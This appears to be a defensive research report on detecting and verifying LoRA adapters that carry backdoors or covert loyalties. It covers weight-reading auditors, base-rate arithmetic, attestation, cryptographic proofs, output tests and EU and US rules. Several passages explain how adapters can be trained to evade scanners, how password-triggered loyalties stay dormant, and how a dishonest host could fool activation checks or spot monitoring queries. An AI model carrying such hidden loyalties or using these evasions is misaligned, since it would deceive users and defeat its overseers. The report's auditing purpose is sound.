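A reviewer can use a score to spot an unusual adapter, but also needs to know what the adapter does. *LoRAcles* (2026) describes language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Training these models requires no examples of backdoors. The models are given many adapters, each trained on a few documents, and learn to answer questions about those documents from the weights alone. Performance improved steadily as the number of training adapters rose to 100,000.

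*LoRAcle* describes how a version for a 30-billion-weight Qwen coding model feeds an adapter's weights to the reader. For seven kinds of matrix in each of the model's 48 layers, the software takes the 16 strongest directions in the update, 5,376 in total. It adds these to the reader's internal activations at reserved places in the prompt, roughly as if each were a word. The reader then receives a question about them.

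To check that the reader used this information, the developers tested it on 181 adapters it had never seen. Its prediction error on the correct answers was 1.80 with the right adapter's directions, 2.49 with random numbers and 2.68 with another adapter's directions. Another adapter's directions led to more error than random numbers did, as one would expect if the reader was using the directions.

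*LoRAcles* reports the best results yet on AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours. It also reports the first worthwhile success at describing triggers that depend on meaning, which is the kind a narrow loyalty would have. More detailed scores come from ceselder (2026), in *blessed_run_2*, a Hugging Face page about an interim version from April 2026:

| Test | At least one answer right | Average answer right |
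|---|---|---|
| AuditBench (56 models, six answers each) | 78.6% | 56.0% |
| Naming the trigger of a new backdoor (20 backdoors, four answers each) | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| Other unfamiliar models (22 models, eight answers each) | 45.5% | 27.4% |

The second column is more reliable, because an auditor who gets six conflicting answers can't tell which is right. Even those figures are probably too optimistic, since the developer picked this version for its scores on these same tests. As with other tools, models trained on example conversations and then strongly trained to conceal their behaviour were the hardest to audit.

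Another version, ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, accepts adapters of different ranks. It gave at least one right answer for 48.2% of the AuditBench models, but only 13.1% of its individual answers were right. According to the same page, loosely worded answer keys can inflate such scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. It is therefore hard to say whether LoRAcles beat the reporting adapters described earlier, for which Anthropic also claims the best results on AuditBench. The two projects may also have used different base models, judges and numbers of guesses.

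The readers' errors matter more than the ranking. *LoRAcles* reports that the readers tend to invent things and find only the most prominent changes, which limits their use on adapters trained for more than one narrow purpose. *LoRAcle* adds that the reader reliably identifies the subject of an adapter's training but can attach the right event to the wrong name. The name is the most important part of a secret loyalty, because a reader that correctly reported a slant in arms procurement but named the wrong supplier could send investigators after an innocent company.

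Each reader also works only with adapters for its own base model, so a hub would have to train a new reader for every base model it supports and for each new version of those models.

### One harmful file among ten thousand

Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 10 are harmful, and a scanner that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Nobody knows the real number of harmful adapters, so the 10 is only an assumption. The scanner would produce

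99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

false alarms. Reviewers would receive about 1,010 flagged files, and only 1 in 101 would be harmful. The scanner is 99% accurate in the usual sense, yet nearly everything it flags is innocent. The table shows how the result depends on the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless adapters wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged adapters that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,998 | 0.05% |
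| 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% |

Published tests are far too small to show that a scanner can reach the false-alarm rate in the last row. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 harmless adapters for each base model, but a scanner that wrongly flags 6% of harmless adapters would get that result on a set of 50 about one time in twenty. Such a scanner would raise 6,000 false alarms on the hub. Demonstrating a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless adapters with no false alarms. The harmless adapters in these studies were also much tidier than public ones. Aharon and colleagues found that many public adapters name the wrong base model or barely change anything, and a scanner might well flag such files because they are odd.

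A second test can reduce the number of false alarms. If the hub ran a slower test on the 1,010 flagged adapters, also with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 10 innocent files would remain alongside the harmful ones. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, and a badly made adapter could trigger both. The second test also couldn't catch harmful adapters that the first one missed.

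A company hosting a thousand adapters would get only about ten false alarms at a 1% rate, few enough to investigate each one and ask the customer what the adapter is for. The company also knows who uploaded each file, which a public hub often doesn't. Scanning files therefore looks more useful to a host than to a hub, even though it is the hub that can't afford the alternatives.

### Attacks the detector has not seen

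Besides avoiding false alarms, a scanner has to catch the harmful adapters. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether scanners still do so when the attack changes. They compared hand-made statistics with a 3-billion-weight language model trained to answer questions about another network's weights. Its training included networks with ordinary faults, such as parts that had stopped working, but no backdoors. The table gives the AUC for four kinds of attack.

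| Attack | Size of the weights | Best hand-made statistic | Trained weight reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Backdoor trained to hide from the statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Backdoor that uses a different part of the network | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Weak backdoor that works only some of the time | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The best hand-made statistic did very well on the attack it was designed for but was no better than guessing on two of the others. The trained reader was never the most accurate on familiar attacks, but its accuracy never collapsed. Kabra and colleagues also cite Pitzalis and colleagues, who independently found that detectors of poisoned adapters lose their accuracy on unfamiliar attacks.

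The networks in this experiment had only about 2,000 weights, far fewer than a single adapted matrix in a commercial model. Even at that size, the detector wrongly flagged 20% of clean networks at the setting that caught 94% of ordinary backdoors (first row of the hub's table). Kabra and colleagues describe scaling up as the main open problem.

An attacker can also train an adapter to evade a particular scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that compares a suspect model's weights with a trusted reference and scores every token, adjusting for how much each token's score normally varies among clean fine-tunes. It can often put part of the trigger at the top of a list of 49,152 tokens or more without running the suspect model. This would help a reviewer more than a simple warning, because it suggests what to test. But in the paper's own experiments,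 an attacker could use training to suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. A hub that published its scanner would let attackers train against it, while a secret scanner would be harder for outsiders to check.

None of these studies tested an adapter with a secret loyalty, and there are reasons to expect the detectors to do worse on one. Many of the poisoned adapters had learned to give a fixed response, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues attribute their success at detection to the way such a simple link dominates the update. Lamerton and Roger trained their narrow loyalty on about 60,000 varied conversations, so the adapter might look much like one trained for ordinary chat. Running the detectors on their adapters would take little work, though a fair test would also need harmless adapters trained on a similar number and kind of conversations.

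### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners may solve some of these problems, but there is a theoretical limit. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no test can detect certain backdoors in a feasible amount of time. The proofs assume, as modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

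The paper's two main results apply to adapters to different degrees. The broader one concerns testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who can't forge a signature will not find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. This works for essentially any classifier, but the result doesn't cover hiding the component from someone who can read the weights. An adapter also can't add a component. It can only make low-rank changes to existing matrices, and the proof doesn't establish whether such changes can implement a signature check.

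The other result matters for file scanners because the tester can't detect the backdoor even with access to all the weights and the training data. However, it covers much simpler networks, in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker chooses those numbers so that they contain a secret pattern but look random to every efficient test. The proof doesn't transfer directly to LoRA, because training changes its initially random matrix A and there is no agreed description of what a clean adapter's weights should look like. Nobody has proved that an adapter can be built with a backdoor that is provably invisible in the weights, or that it can't.

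Kabra and colleagues cite later work by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who used cryptography to build backdoors that no efficient method can trigger without the key. Searching for the trigger by querying the model therefore fails. The backdoors could still be detectable in the weights, and Kabra and colleagues suggest that a future weight reader might find them if it could carry out parts of the model's computation itself.

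The theorem best protects secret loyalties that are triggered by a password. A principal who can send the model a signed message could keep a loyalty dormant through any amount of questioning. A narrow loyalty meant to work on ordinary users can't hide this way, because those users don't have the key. It must respond to things people say in normal conversation, which an auditor can say too.

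## How can anyone establish which adapter answered a request?

Even a thorough audit that finds nothing wrong with an adapter helps a customer only if the server applied that adapter, at the right strength and on the right base model, when it answered the customer's request. The model name in the request can't prove this, because vLLM, for example, can replace an adapter's weights without changing its name.

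The host has the best evidence because it holds the adapter files and runs the machines. It can share file fingerprints and loading records, or use hardware and mathematical methods that make its statements harder to fake. Without the host's help, a customer can only look for clues in the answers.

### Fingerprints and signatures

A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte digest for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. If an auditor publishes the digest of the adapter they tested, anyone with a file can check whether it is the same adapter. Customers rarely have the file, so they usually depend on the host to make the comparison.

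Rewriting an adapter's matrices can get it past a blocklist but not past a list of approved files. A rewritten copy of an approved adapter fails the check, so its owner has to request a new approval.

The digest must cover more than the matrices. An adapter's settings file normally determines its scale, and changing the scale changes the model. When Li, Ma and Yan set an adapter's scale to zero, its answers matched the base model's in all 144 comparisons (*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, 2026). A host could therefore load the audited matrices and serve a model that no auditor had tested. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the American research organisation MITRE and two companies, recommends signing a list that covers the weights, the settings and the tokenizer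 (the component that splits text into tokens). For an adapter, the list should also include the digest of its base model.

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key to sign the file's digest. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed it and that the file has not changed since. Red Hat advises companies to record who trained each adapter, on which base model and on what data, and to sign that record. The signing tools already exist, but the company says the discipline of using them for adapters is missing. A signature shows who vouched for a file, but it doesn't show that the adapter is safe, because a contractor can also sign an adapter trained to have a covert loyalty.

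A correct check can be out of date by the time the server loads the file. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing a file of base model weights just after the server had verified it. All 180 answers changed when the server reopened the file to load it, and none changed when it loaded the copy it had already verified in memory. Keeping the file on a read-only disk also worked, because nobody could replace it. The experiment swapped the base model's weights, but an adapter file on a writable disk has the same weakness.

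### Registries and loading logs

A registry is a list of approved adapters, ideally with each one's digest, base model version, audit and permitted customers. It works only if the servers load only the adapters on it. Red Hat recommends keeping adapters in a private store, loading approved ones when the server starts, and automatically blocking any installation that allows loading at run time. Red Hat's registry for tracking approved versions was still a preview feature in September 2026.

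A server log needs an entry for each request as well as for each adapter load. Suppose a nurse questions an answer she received. If the log records only that fifty adapters were in memory when she asked, investigators have fifty candidates. They need an entry for her request that gives the digests of the base model and the adapter, and the scale applied to the adapter. Ordinary installations may record much less. Red Hat found that loading an adapter into a running vLLM server left no audit entry beyond the standard web-server record of a successful call.

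The host writes these records, so a customer has to trust that nobody has altered them. Banerjee and Aarne list tamper-proof logging among the basic protections for AI infrastructure, along with access controls and programmes to catch disloyal staff. A public log that allows additions but not deletions can make tampering visible. Tinfoil, which sells access to models running on protected hardware, publishes the measurements of each software release in such a log, as its *Attestation Architecture* describes. Spina and colleagues propose logging the results of security checks in the same way, so that a host would be caught if it gave customers results that differed from the log.

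A public log makes entries hard to remove, but it doesn't ensure that a host records every adapter it loads. If a host loads an extra adapter without recording it, the log will show no sign of tampering. To rule this out, customers need evidence that the server's software can't load an adapter without approval or without recording it.

### Attestation of the serving machine

Attestation can provide evidence of which adapter answered a request. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's own administrators can't read or alter. As the program starts, the processor calculates digests of the loaded software, called measurements, and signs them with a key built into the chip. Anthropic describes the signed result as proof that the protected area is running the expected code. A customer's software compares the measurements with those of the version an auditor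 approved, and sends its question only if they match.

The host has to use suitable hardware, somebody has to publish the approved measurements, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The customer must also know that the report came from the machine answering the question. In Li and colleagues' system, the customer sends a fresh random number, and the signed report covers that number and the key that encrypts the connection, so a host can't reuse an old report or submit one from another machine.

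By default, attestation does not cover an adapter loaded after the machine launches. The processor measures the machine's state at launch, and the weights load from disk afterwards (Tinfoil, 2026). NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* likewise allows a protected machine to fetch its weights from another service after it has started. Cohere, an AI company, says its attestation evidence covers, among other things, the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the inference workload and the container policy, which restricts what may run. These measurements cover an adapter file only if the workload or the policy fixes which file may load.

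Tinfoil's solution for weights is to include their fingerprint in what the processor measures at launch:

1. A program divides the weights into blocks of 4 kilobytes and calculates a digest for each. It then calculates digests of groups of digests, and repeats this until a single 32-byte digest remains.
2. The machine receives this final digest as part of its start-up settings, which the processor measures.
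3. Whenever the server reads a block from disk, the operating system recalculates the digests that lead from that block to the final one. If they don't match, the server gets an error instead of the data.

By checking the launch report, the customer can infer which weights the server will be able to read from that disk. The method made loading about 80% slower in Tinfoil's worst-case test, but it doesn't slow answers once the weights are in GPU memory. It also works for weights the owner keeps secret, since users can see that the digest hasn't changed without seeing the weights.

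The same technique could protect a disk of approved adapters, but it checks only what the server reads from that disk. If the approved software also accepts adapters from elsewhere, the server can run an unchecked adapter while the attestation remains valid. An auditor therefore has to confirm that the measured software and settings disable every other way of loading adapters.

Checks can also continue after launch. In Spina and colleagues' framework, software inside the protected area repeatedly inspects the machine and publishes signed results. If the machine stops reporting for about twice the normal interval, the system marks it as failed. The inspections could miss an adapter that is loaded and removed between them, but the framework also verifies weight files as the machine decrypts them, and Spina and colleagues recommend recording the files' digests.

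Li and colleagues have come closest to a full answer for adapters. They ran a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights inside a protected Intel machine, along with a secret rank-16 adapter that extracted booking details from conversations. The adapter's owner released the decryption key only after checking the machine, and the customer made a separate check before sending any text. When the researchers altered the program but kept its declared name, the measurements no longer matched, and neither the key nor the customer's text was sent. The adapter's answers differed from the base model's in all 144 comparisons, which confirmed that it was active. The protected service took about 0.9% longer than running the model directly inside the same machine, which doesn't include any slowdown from the protected hardware.

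This system has two limits. The cloud machine's security components were out of date, so it failed the researchers' strict policy and they had to use a looser one. The system also serves only one fixed adapter. Li and colleagues leave switching between adapters to future work, and suggest that each request's authorisation could include the adapter's identity. Until someone builds that, a host would need a separate protected machine for each adapter, which would give up the main saving of multi-adapter serving.

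Attestation also can't show that an approved adapter is harmless. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious software image from the model's provider among the threats that confidential computing doesn't stop. An adapter with a covert loyalty would pass every check in Li and colleagues' system if its owner had approved it, and the customer would never be allowed to read the file. The customer needs an auditor who has examined the file and published a digest that matches the attested one.

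### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. In principle, a host could prove that it used the audited adapter while keeping the weights private. The verifier wouldn't have to trust the host or the maker of the host's chips.

*ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) proves only the adapter's part of the computation. The user runs the base model. At each matrix W that the adapter modifies, the user sends the input x to the adapter's owner, who returns the update BAx. Afterwards, the owner produces a proof for each matrix, showing that the updates match the declared adapter. The user can check each proof in a second or two.

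Producing the proofs takes much longer. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model with 80 adapted matrices, each proof took about 47 seconds, plus 55 seconds of set-up. Run one after another, the 80 set-ups and proofs would take more than two hours. The test input was only three sequences of five tokens each. The proofs also do not cover the base model's own calculations, though Roy and colleagues say that committing to its activations would be a step towards proving the whole answer. To know whether the adapter was the audited one, a customer would also need the auditor to have tied the audit to the same declared weights.

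Proving every calculation takes far more computation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-weight model, and an estimate of 41 days for another system to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), such proofs take minutes per query, which is still too slow for a chatbot. The paper proposes that the host commit in advance to short fingerprints of the model's weights and internal states, so that a customer can check a few of them instead of the whole run.

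Other proofs cover how an adapter was trained. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later published as *VeriLoRA* and unrelated to Roy and colleagues' ZKLoRA, proves that each step of LoRA training was correct. Proving one training step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, depending on the model, and checking the proof took less than 4. Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty needed about 60,000 training conversations. At 122 seconds each, proving one pass through them would take about 85 days, even for the smallest model tested.

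A valid training proof would not rule out a covert loyalty, because the proof hides the training data and correct training on poisoned data still produces a poisoned adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) tries to narrow this gap by tying the proof to a declared base model, data set and training policy. An auditor who had checked that data set would then know the adapter was trained on it. To connect the adapter to a particular answer, the customer would still need either a digest check and attestation or a proof of the answer itself.

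### Testing the answers from outside

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that needs no help from the host. The tester collects several answers to each of a set of prompts, from both the service and a trusted copy of the model, measures how much the two sets of answers differ, and calculates how often a difference that large would arise if both came from the same model. With 25 prompts and about ten 50-token answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

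The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for auditors, who can't expect to guess what an unknown adapter was trained on. However, Gao and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning, not adapters.

LoRA changes are harder to detect than full fine-tuning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cheaper test than Gao and colleagues' for services that reveal the log probabilities of likely next tokens. The test sends a one-letter prompt, asks for a single token, and repeats this ten times for each of the two versions it compares. It then checks whether the average log probabilities have shifted by more than the server's normal fluctuations. Hourly testing for a year would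 cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Across five models and many small changes, the new test had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the older one. It could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, but every method had difficulty detecting rank-8 LoRA changes.

This is probably because LoRA changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did. In the smallest model, 256 training steps moved the weights about 250 times less with LoRA. The adapters were deliberately subtle, trained on at most 512 examples at a very low learning rate. An adapter trained on tens of thousands of conversations would probably be easier to detect, but Chauvin and colleagues' results don't show how much easier.

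### How many tokens a test needs

A tester who knows the probabilities that two models give to each token can do much better. Suppose investigators have found a suspicious adapter and want to know whether it or the base model alone wrote a customer's saved answers. For each token, they divide the probability under the adapted model by the probability under the base model, then multiply the odds that the adapter was used by the result. If the base model gives a word a 50% chance and the adapted model gives it 55%, seeing that word multiplies the odds by 1.1. Seeing the only alternative, which has a 45% chance under the adapted model and 50% under the base model, multiplies them by 0.9.

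If the adapted model did write the text, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by the KL divergence between the models for each token. Take a divergence of 0.0043 nats per token, in the range Lamerton and Roger measured for their loyal models in ordinary chats. To go from even odds to 1,000 to 1, the investigators need on average

ln 1000 / 0.0043 ≈ 6.9 / 0.0043 ≈ 1,600 tokens

Investigators who start at even odds would typically need about 1,600 tokens to reach odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the adapter was used. That is only a few long answers, and none of them has to show the loyalty. If the adapter's effect on the text consists of many small shifts, exactly 1,600 tokens will fall short of those odds about half the time, and reaching them nineteen times out of twenty would take roughly 3,800. Investigators who at first thought there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the adapter was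 used would be at about even odds after 1,600 tokens and would need another 1,600 to be as confident.

A tester who knows only the base model needs more text because they don't know which tokens to look for. In the two-word example, the base model assigns both words the same probability, so neither is surprising by itself. If the adapter always favoured the same word, the tester could detect it by counting. In real text, the favoured word changes from one position to the next, and small shifts in unknown directions don't add up, so the tester has to repeat the same prompts until the differences at each position become visible. Gao and colleagues' test, for example, used about 12,500 tokens from the service and as many from the trusted copy to detect changes that may have been larger than this one.

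Karvonen and colleagues found a way around this problem that needs some help from the host. A server chooses among likely tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier with the same seed, prompt and weights can rerun the calculation and should get nearly the same text. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

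With an agreed seed, a verifier could check for an unauthorised adapter without knowing anything about it. In the two-word example, the base and adapted models would choose different words about 5% of the time, compared with less than 2% from ordinary numerical noise. If real shifts were as evenly spread, a few hundred tokens should be enough to detect the adapter. If the host had kept the seeds, the verifier could also check a customer's real conversations afterwards. The verifier would need the base model and the audited adapter, so this check suits an auditor better than an ordinary customer. If the model is openly available, a tester can check without the host's help by asking the service to always pick the most likely token.

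Karvonen and colleagues also tested a faster method, in which the host sends compressed copies of the model's internal activations. It detected the 4-bit compression of the model with only two tokens, but a dishonest host could defeat it by writing the answer with a loyal adapter, running the audited model over the finished text, and sending the activations from that second run. These would match perfectly, because the method checks that the audited model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote it.

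### Testing the right account

These tests examine only the model that answers the tester. If the server applies an adapter only to one ministry's requests, tests from a researcher's own account will never reach it. The test has to use the ministry's account and its route to the model, or examine the ministry's saved answers.

If the ministry has an approved adapter, the tester also has to compare those answers with answers from the base model with that adapter on. The approved adapter should change the model's answers, so a test against the base model alone would raise an alarm even when nothing was wrong.

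Even a test from the right account can fail if the host recognises it. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a host could identify monitoring queries and give consistent answers only to those. An hourly request containing a single letter would be easy to spot. Checking saved conversations is safer because the host has already answered them, though the tester needs to know the settings the host used to choose tokens.

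### A detected change has no obvious purpose

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected openly available models, whose users might reasonably have expected the weights to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The test can't distinguish a new adapter from compression, a software update or different hardware, so any of these could have caused the changes.

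The size of a change is no better a guide. Lamerton and Roger's diluted models suggest that training on ordinary chats can shift a model's answers more than a loyalty does, so a harmless customer service adapter could be much easier to detect than one that favours a politician. Investigators can't tell whom an adapter favours from a change alone, so an unexplained change is a good reason to ask the host for the adapter file and its loading records.

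## Do current rules require adapters to be audited?

None of the main AI rules in the European Union or the United States requires an independent audit of each adapter. Most apply to developers of very large models, with size measured by the computation used in training, and training an adapter uses very little. Rules about finished products and government purchases come closer to requiring one, because they concern what the customer receives.

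### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) set out how it interprets those duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will enforce the Act in line with them.

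As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). Above 10²⁵, the law presumes the model carries "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it from attack.

Whether these duties cover a later adapter depends on who adds it. The Commission treats any change made by the provider, or on its behalf, after the main training run as part of the same model, even after release. A developer that adds its own adapter must therefore keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing those risks. Anyone else who changes the model, such as a customer, becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's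 indicator for such a change is that it used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

### How far a LoRA run falls below the threshold

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text. Suppose a base model has 7 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²³ operations

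and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²³. Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations. If each had 500 tokens, one pass through them is 30 million tokens, which takes about

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations

This slightly overstates the adapter's share, because LoRA training skips part of the calculation for the frozen weights. The run is still about a factor of 170,000 below the threshold. The number of weights cancels out, so the shortfall would be the same for a larger model trained on the same amount of text.

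A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The table applies both versions to the same 30 million tokens of adapter training.

| Base model (15 trillion training tokens) | Threshold | Adapter run | Threshold ÷ run |
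|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, compute known | 2.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 170,000 |
| 7 billion weights, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 26,000 |
| 400 billion weights, compute known | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 170,000 |
| 400 billion weights, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 46,000 |

Even if the run made ten passes through conversations ten times as long, it would still be about 260 times below the lowest of these thresholds.

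The Commission chose the one-third compute threshold because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. It accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today, and according to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Compute may be a fair guide to new capabilities, but it is a poor guide to loyalties, since a rank-1 adapter can make a large model broadly misaligned. The threshold is only an indicator and each case needs its own assessment, so the Commission could in theory treat a small adapter as a significant change. It would struggle to do so for one bank's adapter, because the Act limits "systemic risk" to harm that can spread at scale.

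Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would face limited duties if the base model were an ordinary general-purpose model. They would have to document the change, follow a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. Someone hiding a loyalty could summarise only the innocent data. If the base model carried systemic risk, the modifier would also have to assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

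Fine-tuning services are a more promising route. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that who counts as a model's modifier may depend largely on who controls its weights, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. A business that trains an adapter on a developer's service never holds the base weights. If the developer counts as the modifier, the adapter becomes part of the developer's model, and the one-third threshold no longer applies. A developer with adapters from a thousand customers would then have to consider all of them in its documentation and any systemic risk assessment. The Commission leaves the question of who the modifier is to case-by-case judgement, and this approach would not cover a company that downloads an open model and adapts it on its own machines.

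### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These rules apply to the whole system in its intended use, so the provider's assessment before sale should cover any adapter the system ships with.

A later change to a system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, and if an outside company made the change, that company takes over the provider's duties. The test has no compute threshold, so even a rank-1 adapter could meet it.

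Suppose a bank buys a loan-scoring system, and a contractor adds an adapter that secretly favours borrowers connected to one business group. The adapter would probably make the system less accurate, and so count as a substantial modification. But only the contractor knows about the bias. The bank believes the adapter just improves the wording of the system's explanations, so it has no reason to order a new assessment. Even a new assessment would, for most high-risk uses, be an internal check by the provider, with no outside auditor.

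The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, so companies have to check which date applies to their system. Many adapters will never fall under these rules because they are used in systems that are not high-risk, such as an assistant that recommends office software.

### Frontier models in three American states

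California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of "frontier models". California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as signed by the governor on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties following in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

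All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification "the developer applies". A developer therefore can't stay under the limit by counting only the original run, but the clause doesn't require a separate assessment of each customer's fine-tuned version. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, and the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) both define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves. The adapter run for the 400-billion-weight model above is about 1.4 million times too small to reach the limit.

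The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is shorter and less specific about whose computing power counts. It would be surprising to read it as counting the original training run toward a customer who continues training somebody else's frontier model, though a lawyer might argue for this. The first version of New York's law also covered models that developers derived from frontier models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Lawmakers then removed that part, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

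The developer's duties could extend to adapters. Before releasing a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. But these larger developers set out in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial, and the three laws don't expressly prevent them from deciding that customer adapters never qualify.

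Most plausible loyalties also fall outside the kinds of harm that count. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with certain weapons, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A broadly loyal model might meet the last condition, but one that steered a ministry's purchases would not.

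Rules on tampering might also cover adapters, since developers must report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights if it causes death or bodily injury. Merging an adapter clearly modifies the weights, but it is unclear whether an intruder who loads one separately has modified them in the legal sense.

### What the Illinois audits could reach

Illinois has the only American AI law that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them.

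From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, and doesn't have to test any model for hidden behaviour. The audit will therefore cover adapters mainly where the company's framework does. If the framework promises that staff screen every customer's adapter before loading it, the auditor must check whether they do, and can see all the materials reasonably necessary to find out. A company that makes such a promise falsely breaks the law. If the framework doesn't mention adapters, the auditor has no promise about them to check, so companies have a reason to promise little.

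The auditor's report must also assess the company's internal controls, so a thorough auditor could still ask who can attach an adapter and what records exist. That would be useful, but it would only check procedures, so a company could pass even if its staff had carefully approved an adapter with a covert loyalty. The audit also wouldn't cover companies that only host other developers' open models, even if they apply thousands of adapters.

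Proposals elsewhere also focus on developers. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft of a federal "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license organisations to audit large frontier developers. The draft had not become law when the firm wrote in July 2026. Virginia has enacted SB 384, but it only orders a study of whether a similar system would work.

### Federal purchasing

American procurement guidance addresses later changes more directly. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* on 11 December 2025. The memo applies to any large language model a federal agency buys, however the agency or a supplier modifies it afterwards, and expires after two years unless the office extends it.

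Under the memo, agencies must ask every supplier for an acceptable use policy, a summary card for the model, system or data, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. The cards come from the original developer, so they may not cover a reseller's adapter. If an agency needs more information, it can ask a supplier that is not the developer to disclose its own changes to the model's output, and the memo lists fine-tuning among them. Agencies should also consider requiring updated disclosures when a supplier adds new components during the contract.

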